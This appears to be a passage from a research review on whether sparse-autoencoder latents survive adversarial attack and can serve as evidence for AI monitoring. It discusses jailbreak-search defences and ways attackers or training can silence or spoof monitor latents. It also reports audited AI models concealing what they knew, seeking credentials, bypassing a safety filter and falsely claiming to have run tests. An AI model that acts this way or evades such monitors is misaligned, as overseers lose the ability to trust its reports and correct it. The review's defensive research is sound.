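The most direct remedy would be to attack the autoencoder while it learns. Its weights would minimise the average, over ordinary texts x, of

‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² + λ S(z(x)) + γ max D(z(x), z(x′)), with the maximum over every x′ in B(x).

S is the usual sparsity penalty, D is a distance between codes, and B(x) is the set of altered texts the attacker may use. The constant γ weights stability relative to accuracy. Each training step would first search for the x′ that changes the code most, then adjust the weights to bring the codes of x and x′ closer. This search is the same problem as Li and colleagues' untargeted attack, so D could use the same smooth measure, the cosine similarity of the raw values.

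Adversarial training would take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues ran the model on 2,000 candidates to attack one position in a text, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens. At that rate, attacking one position in every training text would require running the model on about a trillion tokens. Attacking only one text in a hundred would still take about 21 times as many model runs as ordinary training. A ten-step attack on the embeddings would add the equivalent of roughly 30 runs per text.

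The form of adversarial training that needs the least compute would leave out the model and perturb the activation h directly. For a single JumpReLU latent with encoder weights w, training would not have to search for perturbations, because it could penalise any margin smaller than ν‖w‖, where ν is the chosen limit on how far h can move. But this would protect the latent only if real attacks move h by no more than ν, and we don't know how far they move it.

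Choosing B(x), the set of perturbed inputs, would remain a problem even with more computing power. If B(x) included every one-token change, training would push "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" towards the same code. The dictionary would then be stable because it did not encode negation. B(x) would have to include only changes that preserve meaning, which neither edit distance nor sentence embeddings can reliably identify.

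Stability can also conflict with accuracy. Two texts with the same code have the same reconstruction, so their reconstruction errors must add up to at least the distance between their activations. If an inserted token moves the activation h by 10 units and the code stays the same, at least one of the errors must be 5 or more. A dictionary therefore can't keep the same code and reconstruct both activations well when an attack moves the activation a long way. The only full remedy is to make the model itself more stable.

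### Making the model more robust

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* tests how adversarial training of a language model affects the dictionaries trained on it. The study continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens, one of them in the ordinary way. For the other, half of the loss came from inputs whose token embeddings an attack had moved, by up to a tenth of their average length, to worsen the model's predictions. The same attack then raised the prediction loss of the robust copy by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary copy. The study also required one-step and ten-step attacks to do similar damage to the robust copy, to guard against a defence that works only on weak attacks.

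New autoencoders with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 32 had 2.65 per cent lower reconstruction error for the robust model, and the ranges over three training runs did not overlap. On sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something, the robust model had 1,196 latents active at the relevant words, down from 1,612, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. On another task, which requires naming a year later than a given one, the robust model's score fell from 0.671 to 0.442.

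The study attacked only the model's predictions, not its latents. A change that rewrites the latents but leaves the predictions alone does not raise the loss, so this kind of training does not teach the model to resist it. *Feature Purification* (2020) still gives some reason for optimism. It reports that attacks on ordinary image classifiers mix many features together, while attacks on adversarially trained ones are purer and look more like real images. If language models behave similarly, an attacker would have to change a few features substantially, and the resulting change in the latents might be accurate.

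Ding and colleagues come closest to measuring whether robust training steadies an interpretation. When they retrained single layers on clean and attacked pictures, attacks shifted the concept scores at every retrained layer less than before. For photographs of faces, however, the results for accuracy and stability came apart:

| Retrained layer | Accuracy on attacked pictures (%) | Shift before retraining | Shift after retraining |
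|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 to 88 | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| Fifth | 70 to 87 | 0.225 | 0.173 |
| Last | 70 to 74 | 0.119 | 0.062 |

Retraining the first layer improved accuracy the most but barely stabilized the concept scores. Retraining the last layer nearly halved the shift in concept scores but improved accuracy only slightly. A model can therefore become much harder to fool without its concept scores becoming much more stable. These attacks targeted the classifier's prediction, and ordinary latents, which are learned without labels, might behave differently when attacked directly.

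Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on blurred pictures barely changed the similarity between the codes for sharp and blurred pictures, but they used random corruptions rather than adversarial attacks. Their fine-tuned models also improved only on the kind of corruption they had trained on, so training on blur did not help with noise, or the reverse.

Retraining a model can also make its existing dictionary useless. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that the share of variance a dictionary failed to explain rose from 22 to 128 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, so its reconstructions were worse than having none. Their method penalises both changes that the dictionary cannot express and latents that were inactive before fine-tuning. They designed it to keep CLIP accurate on unfamiliar pictures,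 but a similar penalty might let developers adversarially train a model without replacing and relabelling its dictionary.

### Putting the autoencoder inside the model

Saiyed and colleagues used autoencoders as a defence by replacing the activation h at one middle layer with its reconstruction ĥ, so that later layers received only what the latents could represent. They then ran two automated methods that search for text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. One method uses gradients, including those that pass through the autoencoder, and the other compares candidate texts without gradients.

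Across six models, the gradient method's median success rate fell from 55.0 to 19.05 per cent, and the other method's fell from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent. In each case, the researchers tested the attack on the same version of the model that the search had targeted. The table shows the gradient method's success rates in per cent, where "protected" means the autoencoder is in place.

| Model | Unprotected, plain request | Unprotected, attacked | Protected, plain request | Protected, attack made for unprotected version | Protected, attack made for protected version |
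|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

The Llama results suggest that the defence is weaker than the medians imply. On both protected Llama models, attacks made for the unprotected version worked better than attacks made for the protected one. With Llama 3.1 8B, a plain request worked better than either. The search evidently missed better inputs that were already available. An attacker who chose the best option for each model would have a median success rate of 25 per cent against the protected models and 53 per cent against the unprotected ones, so the defence would still cut the success rate by about half.

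Saiyed and colleagues argue that the autoencoder reshapes the representation rather than merely hiding the gradients, because gradients still pass through it. But those gradients may still guide the search poorly. They report that successive gradients became more alike and that the search on Llama 3.1 8B ended with a 31 per cent higher loss, which they interpret as a sign that the search stalled. They also tried searches three times as long, but they report success rates only for attacks made for one version of the model and tested on the other. These rates do not show whether a longer search would defeat the defence.

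Sparser codes gave more protection. With Gemma-2 9B, the attack success rate rose from 0.9 per cent at an L0 of 11 to 21.2 per cent at an L0 of 310. Attacks also succeeded less often at layer 5 (0.9 per cent) than at layer 35 (51.4 per cent). Both comparisons used only attacks made for the unprotected model. In the main test, attacks made for the protected version of this model succeeded about four times as often, so these trends might be considerably weaker against an attacker who adapts.

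The harm to the model's ordinary usefulness is unclear, because Saiyed and colleagues report no accuracy on everyday tasks. They measure clean performance by how often a model gives a harmful answer to a plain harmful request. This rate fell in five of the six models but rose from 18.8 to 26.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. A fall could also mean that the model is too damaged to write a coherent answer. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing activations with reconstructions makes a model's predictions worse, so some loss of quality is likely. On existing collections of jailbreak prompts, the benefit depended on how success was judged. Average success fell from 23.2 to 16.0 per cent under one automated classifier and from 44.8 to 41.4 per cent under another, but a check for phrases of refusal showed no improvement.

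These figures measure what the model does. They don't show whether a "deception" latent fires when it should, and no attack in the study targeted the latents. The arrangement does prevent information from bypassing the latents through the reconstruction error at that layer. If two prompts have the same code at every token, the later layers receive identical inputs, so the model's output cannot differ. A monitor that reads only a few latents gains little from this, because the model can still use all the others. The autoencoder also becomes a working part of the model, which exposes the model to the kind of tampering that Ahlers and colleagues demonstrated.

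### Cleaning up the latents afterwards

Li and colleagues suggest that future methods might remove noise from the latents or filter out the unreliable ones. One way to remove noise would be to reword a text several times and take a majority vote on whether a latent is active. If a latent fires on 80 per cent of rewordings that contain its concept, a majority vote over 11 independent rewordings would detect the concept about 99 per cent of the time. If it fires on only 40 per cent of them, the vote would detect the concept just 25 per cent of the time. Voting therefore improves latents that are already fairly reliable but makes the others worse. Among the rarer latents that Huang and colleagues studied, average sensitivity was only about 0.5 when 128 latents could be active.

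Rewording may also remove the odd token that an attacker inserted. This can help a monitor, but the latents would then reflect how the model processes the reworded text rather than the prompt it is answering. If the odd token is what makes the model comply with a harmful request, the vote could miss the problem. The rewordings must keep the same level of detail, since Bolik and colleagues found that even one compatible adjective can switch off many of a noun's latents.

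Averaging can sometimes provide a formal guarantee. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, added random noise to the sparse codes of images and took the class that a classifier chose most often. If at least a share p of the noisy copies receive the same answer, that answer cannot change for any shift of the code shorter than

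r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, r is about 0.64. Noise of equal size in every direction overwhelmed the codes at that level, and the method could not certify a single correct answer. When the researchers shaped the noise to match the differences between similar images, the share of correct and certified answers was 63.8 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shaped noise is measured relative to those differences, so the same σ can mean much less noise in total.

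The guarantee also protects only the image's class, so individual latents may still switch on or off. It applies to shifts in the code, and a small change to the picture might cause a large shift in the code. Niazi and colleagues designed the shaped noise for natural variation between images, so its guarantee covers only shifts along the directions in which similar images differ. An attacker is not limited to those directions.

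To filter a dictionary, a developer would collect texts that activate each latent, use the attacks to try to switch it off, and discard it if they succeed too often. With up to 1,000 candidates per position, testing one latent on one 15-token text could take 16,000 model runs. Testing 131,000 latents on ten texts each would take about 21 billion runs, which is impractical, but testing 50 latents chosen for a monitor would take only 8 million.

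Latents that fire on every text would easily survive the attacks, so the filter must also check that each latent distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it. Some latents will survive because the search was unlucky or too short, and the developer would need to attack them again with new texts and a stronger search. Few may remain, given how often one-token changes succeeded in the targeted tests. If no latent for deception survived, the developer would need a different kind of monitor, such as a linear probe, and would have to attack that as well.

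## How far can fragile latents count as evidence about what a model is computing?

Nobody has yet shown that a dictionary resists attack, so anyone who relies on latents has to decide how much to trust them. The sceptical argument for trusting them very little has three steps:

1. A latent's activity is evidence that a model represents a concept only if the latent tracks that concept, firing when the model represents it and staying silent when it doesn't.
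2. Small changes to a text can switch the latent on or off while the concept stays the same.
3. The latent therefore doesn't track the concept, and its activity is weak evidence.

A latent can be evidence for a concept even if it tracks that concept imperfectly. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For example, if a latent fires on 80% of deceptive texts and 2% of honest ones, its firing is evidence of deception because it is 40 times as likely on a deceptive text as on an honest one.

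The claim about small changes is true of many latents, but the published success rates overstate how well established it is. Li and colleagues switched off about 90 per cent of latents in their targeted tests, but they chose those latents by activity rather than by label. Their probes confirmed only that one broad property of each text survived. We still don't know how often an attacker can switch off a well-labelled latent while its concept remains.

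The conclusion would not follow even if an attacker could fool every latent. Misleading inputs would then exist for every latent, but how common they are among the inputs someone examines depends on who chose those inputs and why.

### How an attacker changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much an attacker matters:

odds of deception after the latent fires = odds before × P(fires | deceptive) / P(fires | honest)

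The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The further it is above 1, the stronger the evidence, and at 1 the latent's firing provides no evidence.

Suppose one transcript in 100 is deceptive, and a "deception" latent fires on 80 per cent of deceptive transcripts and 2 per cent of honest ones. Among 10,000 transcripts, it fires on 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. So about 29 per cent of the transcripts it fires on are deceptive, compared with 1 per cent overall.

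Now suppose that whoever produces the deceptive transcripts can stop the latent from firing on 90 per cent of those where it otherwise would. It then fires on only eight of them. If someone else wants to cause false alarms, controls a tenth of the honest transcripts, and makes the latent fire on 60 per cent of the ones they control where it otherwise wouldn't, it fires on about 780 honest transcripts in total. Both success rates are close to those that Li and colleagues reported for their targeted attacks, though rates for a real deception latent could be quite different.

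| Attack | Fires on deceptive (%) | Fires on honest (%) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of deception if it fires (%) | Chance of deception if silent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2 | 40 | 29 | 0.2 |
| Silencing | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 80 | 7.9 | 10 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Both | 8 | 7.9 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When both attacks are under way, the chance of deception is 1 per cent whether or not the latent fires, so the latent gives no evidence about deception. Silencing alone does most harm to people who are reassured when the latent doesn't fire. Without an attack, the chance of deception falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent when the latent doesn't fire, but under the silencing attack it falls only to 0.9 per cent.

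### Are misleading inputs rare in practice?

One reply to the sceptic is that ordinary texts seldom contain the changes that make a latent misleading. Some evidence supports this for strongly active latents, since substituting synonyms switched off none of those that Li and colleagues tested. Weakly active latents are much less dependable, because a new format or an irrelevant opening sentence can switch off nearly half of the active latents, even when nobody has searched for a change that would do so. On ordinary text, a strong activation is therefore better evidence than a weak one, and the absence of activation can be hard to interpret.

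The reply fails when someone is searching for exceptions, because misleading inputs can be very rare among all inputs but common among the ones that matter. Suppose that one user in 10,000 makes harmful requests openly, and another one in 10,000 uses a search to disguise them. The search then affects only 0.01 per cent of users, but half of those making harmful requests. If these users all make the same number of harmful requests, and a harm latent has the same rates as the deception latent above, it now catches 44 per cent of harmful requests instead of 80. Its average likelihood ratio is still fairly high, at 22, but nearly all the harmful requests it catches are undisguised.

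### Classifiers are fragile too

A second reply is that spam filters and image classifiers are useful despite adversarial examples. People can rely on these classifiers because they can count the mistakes on examples with known answers. For a latent, the known answer would have to be whether the model represents the concept. Nobody can observe that directly, so an analyst usually lacks figures like the 80 and 2 per cent in the example.

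A developer can more easily measure how well latents detect a property of the text. Smith and colleagues did this for harmful intent and published negative results in 2025. They made the task difficult by including both jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to generalise better than a linear probe on the whole activation, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

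They found the opposite. The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not even fit the training data. Classifiers that combined about 20 latents did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations. The dictionary may lack the relevant directions or represent them badly. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no latent for it, and the probe would succeed by combining many concepts. The results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, an analyst searching the dictionary for a "harmful intent" latent would probably find one with a plausible label, but it would be a poor detector.

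The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar results. They also mention a study of biology-related misuse in which latents performed slightly better, so the probe's advantage on harmful intent may not extend to every concept.

### Would probes or neurons do better under attack?

Experiments by Li and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues don't show that developers should replace latents with linear probes, because neither group's search was designed to fool a probe. In Li and colleagues' experiments, probes kept working on texts that had lost most of their original top latents, but the search had targeted those latents. Smith and colleagues' prompts included a suffix from a gradient search, but that search was designed to make a model comply.

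A probe can be fragile for the same reason as a JumpReLU latent. Both compare a weighted sum with a cutoff, so a small change in the activation can flip the result when the sum is close to the cutoff. The same token search would work on a probe, and would be simpler to set up because the probe's score is already a smooth quantity that the search can minimise.

Probes are easier to repair than latents. A developer who finds texts that fool a probe can label them, add them to the training data and train a new probe with little compute. Repairing a latent this way would mean retraining the dictionary, which might change what thousands of other latents respond to. The developer would still have to test the new probe against new attacks, since training on old ones doesn't guarantee resistance to them.

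Using raw neurons avoids the encoder's errors, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It therefore tends to have a lower likelihood ratio for any one concept even before an attack, and an attacker has more ways to activate it. A fair comparison would run the same search, with the same number of attempts, against a latent, a probe and a neuron for one concept, and would check each time that the model still represents the concept.

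### Do causal tests settle what a latent represents?

A third reply is that the evidence for a latent includes interventions as well as its activity. Researchers remove or strengthen the latent and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. An attack on the encoder doesn't invalidate these results. But the tests bypass the encoder, so a latent can pass them and still fire on texts that don't fit its label.

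More seriously, Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries can pass causal tests too. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2 2B and compared them with three restricted kinds. They froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values in one kind, and the encoder's weights in another. In the third, "soft-frozen" kind, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8.

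Their causal test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a word without altering others. For example, it transfers some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as its language. A learned mask selects which latents to transfer. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

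| Autoencoder (BatchTopK) | Causal editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.63 |

In a test of how well a single latent detects a known concept, the dictionary with a frozen decoder did as well as the fully trained one, with an accuracy of 0.70 at one sparsity level. The dictionary with a frozen encoder reached 0.65, and guessing would give 0.50. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

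The soft-frozen dictionaries, which produced the closest matches, were only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a learned part of length 0.6, and the encoder was free to learn. When the directions were completely random, causal editing was clearly worse. But a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of at most 0.6 to it, which is far short of a full match, and a dictionary of such latents passed the tests. Good scores therefore don't show that individual latents match the model's features.

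The causal score also depends on a mask that can combine many latents, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. Removing a single latent from a single transcript is a more specific test. If removing a "deception" latent makes the model answer honestly, and removing other latents of similar strength doesn't, the latent's direction probably mattered in that transcript, though the latent may not fire next time.

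### Do latents match features without an attacker?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial data whose true features were known. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and sparsity.

When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. This is a bad sign for monitoring, because a concept such as sabotage is likely to be rare in training text. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. BatchTopK came close to only three of the 3,200, although it still explained about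 67 per cent of the variance.

The paper argues that real activations would be even harder, because real features are correlated. But its artificial data may be harder in one respect, because it has fewer dimensions relative to the number needed. A rough rule from compressed sensing is that finding K active features among N takes about K log(N/K) dimensions. For the artificial data, that is 20 × ln(160), or about 101, and the test had 100. A model with 2,304 dimensions, 70,000 features and 60 active at a time would need only about 420. Nobody knows the true numbers for a real model, so the 7 to 9 per cent recovery shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while finding very few of the true features, but it doesn't show that real dictionaries find so few.

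Another difficulty is that several codes can fit the same activation equally well. In the example with three directions in two dimensions, v2 + v3 and 1.67 v1 + 2.33 v3 both equal the activation (−0.2, 1.4), apart from rounding. Each code uses two latents, but the first uses latents 2 and 3 while the second uses latents 1 and 3. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this can happen with a fixed dictionary even when the encoder is continuous. For some dictionaries, every accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a meaningful share of inputs.

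They also found that the codes are nearly unique under certain conditions, mainly that the directions active in any two observed codes, taken together, are close to perpendicular to one another. Their modified autoencoders approximately meet this condition and give more consistent results across training runs. They call consistency a "bare minimum" for uses such as oversight. Two dictionaries can agree and both be wrong, but if a "deception" latent fires in one and nothing similar fires in another trained on the same activations, at least one of them is misleading.

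A lack of active latents is even harder to interpret when the dictionary may have no latent for the concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each type of autoencoder builds in assumptions about how a model stores concepts, and can miss concepts that don't fit them, such as those that need several dimensions instead of one direction. Changing the type of autoencoder can reveal new concepts or hide previously visible ones.

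### Can better dictionaries answer the sceptic?

Li et al. and Korznikov et al. both say explicitly that their results are not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. Smith et al. expect sparse autoencoders to remain useful in some situations, and point out that it is hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that better training could fix.

That is a good reason to continue the research, but it does not make today's latents more reliable. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* grants that some future form of autoencoder might help people monitor and control networks even if current ones do not, but warns against confusing that hope with a belief in the current ones. Anyone who uses a latent as evidence today needs an estimate of how often that particular latent is wrong on the kind of input in question.

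### Forming hypotheses

Fragility matters more the harder someone tries to manipulate the latent. A researcher who uses latents to get ideas faces almost no manipulation, and a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check.

While building their probes, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the formatting, which also helped the linear probe, so their comparison slightly understates what the dictionary contributed. The latent didn't need to be robust, or its label exact, because they had checked the prompts directly.

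Latents also have an advantage over probes here, because a dictionary can reveal a concept nobody had considered, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known one. Still, simpler tools sometimes find the same things. Smith and colleagues mention another group that found similar dataset flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

### Auditing a fixed model

An auditor who examines a finished model can be misled even if nobody is trying to deceive them, because they choose which latents to report from a very large number. If each of 131,000 irrelevant latents had a one in 10,000 chance of seeming to fit an episode, about 13 would seem to fit by luck. A latent is much stronger evidence if the auditor chose it before looking at the episode.

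Anthropic's system cards are a detailed public record of latents used in audits. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that inhibited the model's representations of being evaluated and measured the effect on its behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic tried latents as practical tools for Claude Opus 4.6, alongside two other interpretability methods. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, is much more detailed.

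In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search returned the answer anyway. No worrying latents activated when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the exposure was accidental. Latents related to cheating activated once the answer appeared, and latents related to avoiding suspicion activated as the model disguised how precisely it knew the answer.

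The second inference is much safer than the first. The model's written reasoning discussed how to avoid an implausibly precise answer, so readers could confirm the concealment without the latents. The first inference, that the search was an accident, depends on the relevant latent not firing. If that latent fires on 80 per cent of deliberate searches and 2 per cent of innocent ones, its failure to fire cuts the odds that the search was deliberate to about a fifth. If it fires on only half of deliberate searches, the odds fall to about half.

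Anthropic also checked some latents by steering. In another episode, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while an "unsafe and risky code" latent was active. Strengthening this latent moderately made the model search less, often because it refused the task as unsafe. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered that approach and used ordinary methods. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. The refusals are good evidence that the latent's direction is related to risk. But someone who knew only the label could easily have wrongly predicted that strengthening the latent would produce more unsafe code.

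As a further check, Anthropic trained a version of the model to describe individual activations in words. These descriptions sometimes corrected the obvious reading of the latents. When the model worked around a safety filter, latents for secrecy and policy violations fired, but the descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of bypassing a safeguard, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

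Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain invented details. The descriptions also come from the same model's activations as the latents, so both methods can mislead at once, for example when an odd token moves the activation far from its usual range. An auditor who multiplied the two likelihood ratios as though the methods were independent would be overconfident.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, analyzes the model's internals with a natural language autoencoder instead of sparse latents. The autoencoder turns an activation into a written explanation, an AI investigator compares the explanations with what the model wrote, and people review the results. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, so it isn't evidence that the company found sparse latents unreliable.

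In one of the examples, the model claimed that its new strategy for a computer game had won decisively in its test runs, but the explanations indicated that it had never run them. The corroboration here is good because the session had no tools for running code, so the claim had to be false whether or not the explanations were accurate. The explanations also gave evidence that the model represented the claim as an invention, but there was no outside check on that.

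### Continuous monitoring

A monitor faces the most pressure, because it keeps running while people or training processes respond to it. Users who can see when it blocks a request can learn which wordings get past it by trying one after another, even without the dictionary's weights.

Training can put even more optimisation pressure on latents than the token searches do, because it takes far more steps. If a developer penalised the model whenever a "deception" latent fired, training could reduce the penalty by making the model more honest, or by moving its representation of deception to directions that the encoder doesn't detect. Either change would stop the latent from firing equally well. It therefore matters that Anthropic never used latents' activity as a direct training signal for Claude Mythos Preview.

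Some indirect pressure remained because Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the latents had revealed. If developers keep changing the training until a monitor stops triggering, they favour models that don't trigger it, whether because the problem is gone or because the monitor misses it. That pressure is probably weak when people make a few changes after reading the transcripts themselves, and stronger when an automated process makes thousands.

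Anthropic's monitoring also used latents only to select transcripts for further review. With the cutoff at the top 1 per cent of a reference set, each latent should flag about one ordinary transcript in 100. If one transcript in 1,000 were deceptive and the latent caught 80 per cent of those, only about 7 per cent of flagged transcripts would be deceptive. Later steps removed cases in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and people then judged the most worrying cases by what the model had done. This review lets the system tolerate false alarms well, but it doesn't cover transcripts that the system fails to flag.

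Latents can also lose their value as evidence without an attacker. Anthropic trained its dictionary on a single snapshot of the model and found that the effects of individual latents often changed over the course of training, so a latent that passed every test one month may need testing again the next.

Adding more latents is only a partial remedy, because it can catch more deception without making an alarm stronger evidence of it. Suppose that a second dictionary has its own deception latent, that an attacker can silence each latent 90 per cent of the time, and that the two fail independently. At least one of them fires on about 15 per cent of deceptive transcripts, instead of 8 per cent with a single latent. But false alarms also rise, from 2 to about 4 per cent of honest transcripts, so the likelihood ratio stays at about 4.
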